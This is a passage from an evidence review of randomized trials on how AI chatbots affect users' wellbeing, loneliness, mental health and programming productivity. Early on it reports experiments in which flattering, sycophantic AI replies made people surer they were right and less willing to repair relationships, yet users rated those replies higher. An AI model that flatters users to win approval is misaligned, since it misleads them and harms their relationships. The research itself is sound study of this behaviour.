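Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, avoided the selection problem by randomly assigning people to a flattering or an unflattering AI. In two of their three experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in the place of someone whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that sided with them or with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

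| Effect of flattery | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering AI more and, in the experiment on real conflicts, were 13% more inclined to use it again. When they wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, half of the flattered participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. A company that released whichever version got better ratings would have chosen the flattering one.

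It is less certain that the flattery left people worse off. In the imagined disputes, the forum had judged the user to be at fault, so participants who became surer they were right were probably mistaken. In the real conflicts, some participants may have been right, and persuading them to apologise would not have helped them. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not whether any friendship or marriage suffered. They also had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement, so the difference could come partly from the unflattering AI making people more apologetic than they would have been with no advice. These doubts matter less for judging ratings as a proxy for benefit, because the same change to the AI raised approval and, in disputes where the user was at fault, moved people's judgment in the wrong direction.

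Companies often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people prefer, and use its scores to shape the chatbot. They don't usually train the chatbot on raw thumbs-up clicks. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. The thumbs data would suggest a worse result, but using the preference model still didn't make disempowering replies less common.

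### Advice that people follow

Acting on advice is stronger evidence of valuing it than clicking a button. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether personal advice from AI makes people feel better (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). They had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They randomly assigned most of them to one of eight versions that gave advice on their health, career or relationships, and the rest to a chat about hobbies. About 95% came back two to three weeks later.

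By the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it, and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions about hobbies. More than 60% followed even advice that the researchers' software classed as high-stakes. But personal advice brought no lasting gain in wellbeing over the hobby chat. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies. At follow-up, the difference was −0.02 points on a combined wellbeing score, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

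People who followed the advice gained more wellbeing than people who ignored it, by 0.11 points in the advice groups and 0.17 in the hobby group. An observational study would probably have credited the advice. But a suggestion about gardening seemed to help people as much as one about their marriage, which makes it more likely that motivated people both follow suggestions and feel better over time. The researchers raise this possibility, and add that some participants may have reported following the advice and feeling better because they thought the study expected it.

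The trial can't show whether following the advice helped a little. Personal advice increased the share of people who followed suggestions by only 16 percentage points. Even if following them caused the whole gain of 0.11 points, the average in the advice groups would have risen by about 0.02 points (0.16 × 0.11), well within the margin of error. The results are still evidence against assuming that a product does people a lot of good because three quarters of them follow its advice.

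The trial also doesn't show that AI advice is useless, because everyone in it talked to an AI. Wellbeing in both groups ended up roughly where it had started, but without a group that had no chatbot, we can't tell whether it would have been lower without one. The small harm right after the conversation also depends on the comparison group, since talking about a difficult marriage might be less cheerful than talking about gardening, even with a friend.

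### Liking and attachment

Companies also judge products by how much people enjoy them and whether they want to come back. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested how these measures change over time. The researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open model, that made it behave more like a friend. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the relationship.

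The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions, and they talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

In the first conversation, people found the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm versions more helpful. A company that ran a one-day test would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm versions a month later.

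Attachment, however, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. People with a relationship-seeking version were about 6 points sadder on average, and the difference grew over the month. They were also more interested in having an AI companion in future, yet felt less understood by the AI as time went on. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye.

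Participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the month. Compared with the cold versions, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The 95% intervals rule out a benefit of more than about 0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.10 for social health. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version, but this effect faded over the weeks.

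That comparison shows that warmth didn't help, but it can't show whether four weeks of AI use did, because people with the cold versions were using AI too. To test that, Kirk and colleagues compared the month-long participants with people who had one conversation. Those who spent the month on emotional topics were no better off than the single-conversation group, while those who discussed politics were somewhat better off. These results are less reliable than the rest because people weren't randomly assigned to the two studies, although both groups came from the same pool and the researchers adjusted for how people felt at the start.

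### Do people's choices show what benefits them?

One could reply that researchers should not overrule users' own judgment of what benefits them. Exam scores and wellbeing questionnaires miss a lot of what people get from AI, such as relief from tedious work, entertainment, or conversation late at night. On this view, what people would give up to keep a product measures its value better than any questionnaire. Economists ask for the smallest payment a person would accept to go without the product, which they call willingness to accept.

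In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This fits the lower end of the gains respondents reported. If AI makes someone's work 1.4 times as valuable, then 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 29%, of the work's current value comes from AI.

The figure is much less reliable than this match suggests, and METR calls the evidence weak. Respondents didn't actually have to give up money or AI. METR had Claude estimate their salaries from their employers and locations, and some respondents named sums larger than their estimated pay. Most of the value of an employee's work also goes to the employer, so the payment a worker would want for giving up AI could greatly understate what the AI produces. It could also overstate it if people fear falling behind colleagues who keep their AI. Each of them might then demand a large payment to give it up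 alone, even if they would lose little by all giving it up together.

A deeper problem is that people set the price according to what they believe AI does for them. Someone who overestimates the time it saves will also ask for too much to give it up, so the price and the reported time savings can agree and both be wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers generally used AI on the tasks where it was allowed, though they didn't have to, and those tasks took longer. Perhaps AI made the work more pleasant and they were happy to spend the extra time, in which case their choice was evidence of a benefit. But they also mistakenly believed that AI was saving them time, so their choice to use it is not evidence that it did.

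Even well-informed people may want something more than they enjoy it, as happens in gambling addiction. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the urge to repeat it. If the two diverge with AI, the high price users demand for giving it up could reflect attachment as much as benefit. Users of the relationship-seeking chatbots began to show this pattern, as their enjoyment fell while their attachment grew.

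Kirk and colleagues also looked for the pattern in individuals, and found that 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. That figure alone is weak evidence, because the researchers sorted people into four groups by whether liking and wanting rose or fell, and random changes in people's answers would have put about a quarter in each group. The comparison between versions is better evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to them. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Nearly half of all participants came to both like and want the AI more, as one would expect from a product that people simply enjoy.

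The difference between wanting and liking something is a reason to distrust people's choices mainly when a product builds attachment, as companion chatbots do. It matters little for someone who pays for a tool that sorts invoices and can see that they are sorted. Choices are also better evidence when the person has tried going without. METR suggests that future surveys should actually take away some respondents' AI for a month, with a known probability. People would then have a reason to think hard about the price they name, and those who lost access would find out whether it was right.

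## What happens when people are randomly given AI, or randomly kept from it?

Researchers can run a randomized trial of AI by giving it to people who don't have it or by taking it away from people who do. Recent trials of both kinds have measured effects on mental health and loneliness, with very different results. Distressed people who got a mental health app or chatbot improved more than similar people on a waiting list. Chatbots showed no clear benefit when compared with other activities, such as a daily journal or word games. Regular ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely when researchers kept them from AI for two weeks.

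### Mental health apps compared with a waiting list

The largest of these trials tested Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI chatbot with a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments. The app uses cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change the thoughts and habits that keep them distressed. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) recruited 1,964 women in Mexico through Facebook and Instagram advertisements about emotional wellbeing. The women were aged 18 to 50, had household incomes below about $1,435 a month and reported at least mild distress. Of these women, 983 were randomly chosen to get free access immediately, and the other 981 had to wait six months.

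Over those six months, offering women the app improved their mental health by 0.29 SD on an index of depression, anxiety, stress and general wellbeing. The gain was about 0.30 SD after one and two months and 0.25 SD after six. Across all the surveys, 50% of the women offered the app had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those waiting for it. Since 87% of the women offered the app downloaded it, the effect of using it is about 0.29 ÷ 0.87 = 0.33 SD. Experts asked to forecast the results had predicted a gain of only about 0.12 SD at two months.

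An app could help most people and still make a few much worse, so Angelucci and colleagues also counted severe cases. Severe depression was 2.7 percentage points less common with the app, and severe anxiety 2.3 points. This is good evidence against frequent serious harm, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms. The company restricts the chatbot to mental health topics and has professionals review some conversations, so chatbots without these safeguards may be less safe.

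Attrition was modest and similar in the two groups. The survey response rate was 95% at one month, 94% at two and 82% at six. A bigger worry is that the women knew whether they had the app and rated their own symptoms, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. To test this, the researchers told a random subset of participants what they expected to find, and this did not increase the reported gains. Some women may still have felt better because they expected to, and a comparison with a waiting list can't separate that from the effect of the app's contents.

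Women with the app slept about ten minutes longer a night and reported missing 0.08 fewer days of work a week, a fall of 16%. At the Mexican minimum wage, the extra days of work were worth about $35 per woman over six months, while the app cost about $6 per woman. The researchers also calculate a return of about 400 to 1, but this depends on valuing a year of healthy life at $100,000.

Most of the gain lasted, although the app would have looked like a failure if judged by retention. In the first week, 82% of the women offered the app used it, but only 36% did in the eighth week and 10% in the final week. Their total use averaged 242 minutes, or about four hours in six months.

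After three months, the researchers randomly chose half of the women with the app to keep full access for another three months, while the rest kept only the mood diary. Women who kept full access used the app 39% more than the others but ended up no better off. Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned the useful techniques early and no longer needed the app. The later surveys fit this explanation but don't prove it. In them, women who had been given the app reported more breathing exercises, more writing about their feelings and steadier sleep routines than the women still waiting for it.

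The women with the app were also 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the previous month. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that the app made symptoms manageable enough for some women to seek more help. They estimate that the extra therapy explains at most 5% of the improvement in mental health. But the waiting list could also have contributed to the difference in therapy, because a woman who expects a free app in a few months may put off looking for a therapist.

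The trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot, was smaller and shorter. Heinz and colleagues gave 106 adults Therabot for four weeks and put 104 others on a waiting list (described in Gallagher, 2026, *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*). All had clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Depression scores fell in both groups.

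| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall after 4 weeks | 6.13 points | 2.63 points | 3.50 points |
| Fall after 8 weeks | 7.93 points | 4.22 points | 3.71 points |

By the eighth week, people on the waiting list had improved more than half as much as people with Therabot. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern. A before-and-after study, like the one of the chatbot Ash, would have attributed the users' entire 7.93-point improvement to Therabot, which is more than twice the effect supported by the randomized comparison. The exact size of that effect is uncertain, and Angelucci and colleagues, citing a 2024 account of the trial, put it at only 1.5 points.

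### New and expectant parents with few symptoms

A year-long trial by Norell and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open*, found no benefit from a maternal health chatbot called Rosie. According to Gallagher, the trial enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. It randomly gave half of them access to Rosie and the other half a place in a monthly children's book club, which included free books and optional contact with the study's staff. Rosie users earned 50 cents for each question they asked, up to $45.

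After 12 months, the Rosie group scored 0.10 points higher than the book club on a 21-point anxiety scale (95% interval −0.77 to 0.96) and 0.23 points lower on a 27-point depression scale (−1.05 to 0.59). The groups also did not clearly differ in emergency visits, postpartum checkups, contraception or sleep.

Most participants had little room to improve. At the start, about half scored 3 or less for depression, so they could not have improved by the 3.5 points that separated Therabot users from the waiting list after four weeks. The results make an average improvement of more than about one point unlikely in this group, but Rosie might still help people with serious symptoms. The researchers designed the trial to detect moderate effects and acknowledge that it may have missed smaller ones.

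A different chatbot, Woebot, which delivers cognitive behavioral therapy, did help new mothers with symptoms. 2 Minute Medicine's *Mental health chatbot Woebot shown to help with postpartum depression and anxiety* describes a trial of 184 women who had given birth in the previous six months and screened positive for symptoms. Over six weeks, women given Woebot improved much more than women on a waiting list. The two trials differed in the participants' symptoms, the comparison group, the length and the chatbot, and any of these could explain why only one found a benefit.

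Engagement with Rosie did not indicate its effect. Of the people given the chatbot, 98.4% asked it at least one question, though the payments must have raised that figure. Almost the same share, 98.6%, interacted with Healing at Home, a text-message service that a Philadelphia hospital tried with 290 new mothers in 2020. That project measured engagement and satisfaction but not health, so nobody knows whether its effect on health was as disappointing as Rosie's.

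The randomized comparison found no sign that Rosie made people more anxious or helped them sleep. But within the Rosie group, people who used the chatbot more scored 1.63 points higher for anxiety and slept half an hour longer than people who used it less. The difference in anxiety is probably because anxious parents had more questions.

One randomized result was unfavourable to the chatbot. Among people who were pregnant when they joined, the Rosie group reported 40% more pregnancy complications (95% interval 2% to 92%). The difference did not appear when the researchers analysed all the surveys over time, and they treat it as a question for future research. Rosie might have made people more aware of symptoms, or the result might be chance, since the researchers tested many outcomes.

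*Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* describes a pilot of a Spanish version of the Rosie chatbot. Over three months, anxiety fell by 2.00 points among 15 mothers with the chatbot and by 1.46 points among 13 mothers in a book club. Only the first fall was statistically significant, which is easy to mistake for evidence that Rosie worked and the book club didn't. The falls differed by 0.54 points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 65% of the time.

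### AI companions compared with a journal, word games and another person

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, tested whether a chatbot could make new university students less lonely. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some chatted with Sam, an AI friend the researchers had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in. Others texted another first-year student they did not know, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

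Loneliness fell by around 9% among the students who texted another student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. *No Better Than a Notebook*, a 2026 post on the blog SmarterArticles, reports that it fell by about 2% among those who chatted with Sam, the chatbot, which was no better than the result for those who kept a journal.

Students did report less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), UBC's own account of the study. A company that measured only mood after each chat would have counted Sam as a success. The students who chatted with Sam were also more likely to continue after the study than those who kept the journal, although Sam had not made them any less lonely.

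Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to offer support in return when texting a person. Li suspects that people feel less lonely when they can care for someone else, and that chatbots give them no chance to do so. This is plausible, but testing it would require another trial, such as one with a chatbot that asks its user for help.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from Sam. With about 100 students in each group, chance alone would typically shift the difference between groups by about 0.14 SD, or somewhat less after adjusting for how lonely the students were at the start. First-year students also have many chances to make friends, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions could be more valuable for isolated people, such as elderly adults.

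*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to use the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Both activities involve typing alone on a device and offer something new each day, so a difference between the groups would probably come from the companionship.

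The Replika and games groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a questionnaire measure of how people feel about their relationships and community. Of the 183 people, 28 (15%) dropped out, 12 from the Replika group and 16 from the games group, and the analysis covered only those who finished. With 78 and 77 people left, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, so even a benefit as large as Mindsurf's would have been hard to detect.

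After one and two weeks, the Replika group said they wanted company and support more than the games group did, but Guingrich and Graziano found no such difference at the end of the third week. Replika may have briefly made people want more contact, which could be good or bad depending on whether they looked for it among friends or in the app.

The more humanlike participants found Replika, the more they said it had improved their relationships with family and friends, with a correlation of 0.71 by the end. But those who found it more humanlike did not score significantly better on social health. This is another case in which reported gains did not match a separate measure, although the questionnaire may have missed small improvements.

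The trial found no clear sign of the increase in loneliness that the observational study of Reddit users linked to Replika, but it doesn't refute that study. Researchers paid the trial's participants to use Replika for three weeks, while many of the Reddit users had sought out an artificial friend or partner and may have kept it for a year.

### How the comparator changes the result

A chatbot can look helpful, useless or harmful depending on what the comparison group does. In an invented example, people's distress averages 10 points after a month with a chatbot, and researchers could compare them with three other groups.

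| Comparator | Average distress in that group | The chatbot appears to be |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 13 | 3 points better |
| Daily journal | 10 | No better |
| Daily texts with another person | 9 | 1 point worse |

All three results are correct, and the chatbot's users fare the same in each. A trial with a waiting list tests whether the chatbot is better than nothing. The difference between the groups includes the benefit of having a daily routine, getting some attention and expecting to feel better. People who keep a journal also have a routine, so a trial with a journal tests whether the chatbot is better than just doing something every day. A trial with a human partner tests whether it is better than human company.

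The most useful comparison is with what people would do without the AI. Mexico has one psychiatrist for every 100,000 people, compared with 16 in the United States, according to Angelucci and colleagues. For a woman who would otherwise get no help, a waiting list is a fairly realistic alternative to Mindsurf. A waiting list would be a poor comparison for Sam if students could easily text each other instead.

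An active comparator may also help the people who receive it. Norell and colleagues point out that the book club in their trial could have narrowed the gap between the groups, since new parents may well enjoy free books and occasional contact with friendly staff. Rosie could then have helped people a little and still looked no better than the book club.

AI does not always do worse than human help. In a 2026 trial of distressed university students, those who used a conversational AI platform had lower anxiety after 12 weeks than those in face-to-face group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). Some anxious students may find a private chat easier than talking in a group. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that the investigators still considered the AI "likely best suited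 as an adjunct or early intervention tool".

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues ran a deactivation experiment from May to July 2026, in which 625 American ChatGPT users agreed to stop using AI assistants and were randomly assigned to stop for either 14 days or one day. Participants had used ChatGPT for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. They mostly used it for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

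The control group's one-day break from AI gives everyone the same instructions and the same software. Without it, people who had volunteered to give up AI for money would learn that they had to carry on as usual, and might lose interest and drop out. They would also know that they were the comparison group, which could affect their answers. With the break, the experiment measures the effect of 13 extra days without AI instead of 14, which should make little difference. The break can't fully hide the purpose of the study, because people who give up AI for two weeks may still guess that the researchers expect them to change.

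A browser extension enforced the break by blocking 36 AI sites in Chrome. It also checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including any sent from a phone. If someone used a different assistant on another device, the researchers relied on them to report it. Among those who finished the experiment, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully.

Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part. Without this rule, many of those assigned to go two weeks without AI might have refused or used it anyway. But the rule also excluded people who would have wanted more money, and AI may help those people the most. The results therefore apply to regular users who would give up AI for a fairly small payment.

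Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The published p-value implies a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be very small. People in the two-week group also had more in-person contact (by 0.18 SD) and felt more supported by others (by 0.10 SD). The difference between the groups in how many people they dealt with each day grew over the two weeks. The two-week group's emotional state, broader wellbeing and working hours did not change significantly.

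When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 42% of the answers described an improvement, another 42% described little or no change, and 9% were negative or mixed. In about 8% of answers, people said they had turned to friends, family or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked an AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with coworkers. Such conversations could plausibly make people less lonely even though they are not about feelings.

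Despite the one-day control, attrition was uneven, with 86% of the two-week group completing the final survey but only 74% of the one-day group. The bonuses probably contributed, since people could earn $80 for two weeks without AI but only $5.71 for one day. If loneliness fell more among the extra dropouts from the one-day group than among those who stayed, the experiment would exaggerate the benefit of giving up AI.

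The extra dropouts made up about 13.5% of the one-day participants who would have remained if attrition had been equal. If their loneliness had fallen by 0.3 SD more than that of the people who stayed, the estimate would be too large by roughly 0.135 × 0.3 = 0.04 SD. Unequal attrition could explain the whole 0.10 SD only if their loneliness had fallen by about 0.7 SD more, which seems unlikely in two weeks. The bias is probably smaller than this calculation implies, because the main analysis also used the surveys that people completed before they left. Zhao and colleagues got a similar estimate when they adjusted the final survey for attrition.

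The researchers had planned to compare just the first and last surveys, but later switched to a method that used every survey. They report that the two methods gave estimates of similar size. Still, an effect this small would be more convincing if another team found it too.

Two weeks after the break ended, 442 people answered a follow-up survey, including 76% of the original two-week group and 66% of the one-day group. The two-week group was now 0.16 SD less lonely than the one-day group. Why the difference would persist, or even grow, once people could use AI again is unclear. The two-week group may have kept up the contacts they had made. They also said they were using AI less, but the records of the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT data showed no significant difference in use. Attrition may partly explain the result here too.

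At the follow-up, the two-week group also felt more competent and more autonomous than the one-day group, by 0.18 SD each. Neither difference had been significant at the end of the break. The follow-up result makes it a little more plausible that AI use contributed to the fall in how capable respondents felt in Anthropic's survey, but an effect that appears only in a follow-up needs confirmation.

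The experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT leaves its users worse off overall. The researchers asked people how long they worked but didn't measure how much they got done or how well. Someone who writes reports twice as fast with ChatGPT might have seen more of her colleagues during a fortnight without it, but also been frustrated and unproductive.

### Why new and existing users can differ

Giving people AI and taking it away don't necessarily have equal and opposite effects. Suppose a man always asks his neighbour for help with his computer and usually stays for a chat. In his first two weeks with ChatGPT, he asks it about the computer but still sees her. A year later, he has stopped visiting her. A short trial that gave him ChatGPT would have found no effect on his loneliness, but an experiment that took it away after a year might find one if he started visiting her again. If she had moved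 away by then, losing ChatGPT would leave him with neither, and he might do worse than if he had never used it.

Consistent with this explanation, people who had used ChatGPT for longer became less lonely during the two-week break than newer users did. The amount of time people normally spent on it each day made no detectable difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines. But people were not randomly assigned when to start using ChatGPT, and early adopters also differ from later ones in age, work and other ways.

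New users may also overrate a product because it is new, or underrate it because they haven't learned to use it well. In the trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, most of their advantage in engagement disappeared within a month, so a two-week trial would have overstated their lasting appeal. A programmer might need several months to learn which tasks to give an AI assistant, so a two-week trial would understate the assistant's value.

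If existing users stayed because the product helps them, an experiment that takes it away from them will overstate its value to everyone else. The $40 limit has the opposite effect because it excludes the users who value AI most. A school that wants to introduce an AI tutor should therefore look for trials on students who have never used one. Evidence about people who already rely on ChatGPT has to come from experiments like the one by Zhao and colleagues, who expect such experiments to become more important as it gets harder to find people who don't use AI.

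### Do the trials support a general verdict?

Even trials of similar products give different results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools earlier trials. Across ten studies with 1,301 participants, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 SD, though the results varied a lot between studies. Across eight studies with 1,161 participants, they had almost no effect on anxiety (a reduction of 0.03 SD, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.15 to an increase of 0.09). But the Mexican trial, which had more participants than either set of studies, found that Mindsurf reduced anxiety by about 0.20 SD.

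AI looked better in the trials that compared it with a waiting list, but those trials also recruited people in distress and tested products that offer a form of therapy. The trials of Sam and Replika tested friendly conversation on people who didn't need to have symptoms to join. Because the comparator, the participants and the type of product all changed together, these trials can't show how much each of them matters. A trial that randomly gave distressed people Mindsurf, a journal or a place on a waiting list would help to separate their effects. The MIT and OpenAI trial and the trials of personal advice and relationship-seeking chatbots can't settle the question, because all their randomized groups used AI.

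The evidence supports the claim that an app built around CBT can moderately improve the mental health of distressed people who would otherwise be waiting for help. It does not support the same claim for AI companions, since the trials of Sam and Replika found no reduction in loneliness, though both were too small to rule out a modest one. Using ChatGPT mainly to get things done may leave people slightly worse off socially, but these trials did not measure how much it improved their work.

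The table shows the share of participants who completed the final survey of the main study period, with a dash where the figure is missing.

| AI system | Participants | Comparator | Length | Main result | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindsurf | 1,964 distressed women in Mexico | Waiting list | 6 months | Mental health 0.29 SD better | 82% |
| Therabot | 210 adults with clinically significant symptoms | Waiting list | 8 weeks, with 4 weeks of use | Depression fell by 3.7 points more | – |
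| Rosie | 400 new and expectant parents, most with few symptoms | Children's book club | 12 months | No significant difference in anxiety or depression | – |
| Sam | 296 first-year students | One-sentence journal, or texting another student | 2 weeks | No better than the journal for loneliness; only texting a student reduced it | – |
| Replika | 183 adults | Word games | 3 weeks | No significant difference in loneliness or social health | 85% |
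| AI assistants, taken away | 625 American ChatGPT users | One day without AI | 2 weeks | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower without AI | 86% of the two-week group, 74% of the one-day group |

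## When do randomized trials themselves get the benefit wrong?

Random assignment makes a fair comparison only among the people and tasks that enter a trial. If the people who gain most from AI refuse to take part, the trial can correctly measure the benefit for its participants but understate it for users in general. METR ran into this problem in late 2025, when it tried to find out whether AI still slowed experienced programmers down, as it had earlier that year.

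### METR's second experiment

METR (2026) started the new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks from their own open-source projects. As before, METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In the table, a negative number means tasks took less time when developers could use AI.

| Developers | Change in task time | Confidence interval |
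|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later confidence intervals include zero, so the new data alone don't establish that AI saved time. METR thinks AI probably did save time, and more than these estimates suggest, because of what happened before tasks were randomly assigned.

Developers who joined METR's trial had to agree to work without AI on about half of the tasks they submitted. More developers than before told METR they didn't want to do that, even for $50 an hour on work of their own choosing. These were presumably the developers who expected the most from AI.

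The developers who did join could choose which tasks to submit. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had held some tasks back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Randomization came after developers had chosen whether to join and which tasks to submit, so it could not correct for either choice. METR concludes that its estimate is likely a lower bound on the true speedup.

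### How much a few missing tasks can matter

Suppose developers have 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and they withhold from the trial the 20 tasks that AI would help most.

| | Tasks | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 80 | 10 | 9.5 | 5% |
| Withheld | 20 | 10 | 4 | 60% |
| All tasks | 100 | 10 | 8.4 | 16% |

The trial would measure a 5% saving, less than a third of the true 16%. If the withheld tasks were also longer, taking 20 hours each without AI, the true saving in total working time would be 23%.

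The example assumes that developers know which tasks AI will speed up. In METR's first trial, developers badly overestimated the time savings, so AI might have saved less time on the withheld tasks than they expected. In an outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speedup across all the published data. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers' predictions therefore seem somewhat informative, although TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and did not calculate the uncertainty.

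If developers had withheld a fifth of their tasks, and those tasks would also have gained 12%, the overall speedup would rise only from 6% to about 7%. It would rise much more only if the withheld tasks were very different from even the most promising submitted ones. That is possible, since developers withheld them for this reason, but the trial has no data on them.

TFD also estimated the effect for each developer separately, and the largest was a 25% speedup. A rough adjustment for selection raised the overall estimate to 20%. The adjustment assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing developers gained as much as the one who gained most. TFD deliberately leaned towards large effects and does not offer 20% as a best guess. The assumption that half of the tasks were missing looks too strong, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers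 who withheld any tasks, and each of them may have withheld only a few. METR thinks that selection affected a minority of tasks and developers.

METR cut pay from $150 an hour in the first trial to $50 in the second, which probably made the selection worse. A developer who would tolerate slow work for $150 an hour might not accept it for $50. The cut also makes the two trials harder to compare, because some of the difference in results could come from who was willing to join.

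### Problems after the tasks were assigned

Some developers had trouble recording their time because they would give a task to an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps by itself) and work on something unrelated while they waited. Suppose a developer spends five minutes instructing an agent, does other work for 40 minutes, then spends ten minutes checking the result. Recording 55 minutes would make AI look much slower than it was, since the task took only 15 minutes of her attention. Recording 15 minutes would make AI look slightly faster than it was if switching between tasks slowed her other work.

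Developers were also less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This attrition makes the comparison unfair even among the submitted tasks. If developers gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI would be too low and the speedup would again look too small.

Differences in work quality could also bias the result. Some developers said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they could use AI. Task times would understate AI's value if developers wrote more tests and documentation with it, and overstate its value if they wrote worse code.

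People who have come to rely on AI may be slower without it than they were before they adopted it. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If people have slowed down in this way, the trial would overstate how much AI has improved on their old way of working. This possibility makes METR's lower bound a little less secure, though withheld tasks and missing developers seem likely to matter more.

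### METR's alternatives

METR is considering six other ways to study productivity. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that developers would follow the rules more closely. It could randomly assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, so they would have much less reason to withhold particular tasks. But even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more developers to detect the same effect. The other options are observational data, better questionnaires, tests of what AI agents can do alone, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks.

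Fixing the tasks in advance would prevent developers from choosing what to submit, but it would also miss any gain from doing different work. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer with an eight-hour day. Without AI, she writes four documents and makes four code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change, so she makes eight and still writes four documents.

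gain on old tasks = 8 hours ÷ 6 hours = 1.33

gain on new tasks = 12 hours ÷ 8 hours = 1.50

The first line compares the time her old workload takes without and with AI, and the second does the same for her new workload. The gain in the value of her work lies between these two results if she divides her time sensibly and knows how much AI speeds up each task. If value is the square root of documents × code changes, for example, the gain is 1.41. A trial of her old tasks would therefore understate the benefit, while a trial of the tasks she chose because she had AI would overstate it. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research group, treats its estimates of the time engineers saved as an upper bound.

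### Control groups that use AI, or have too little

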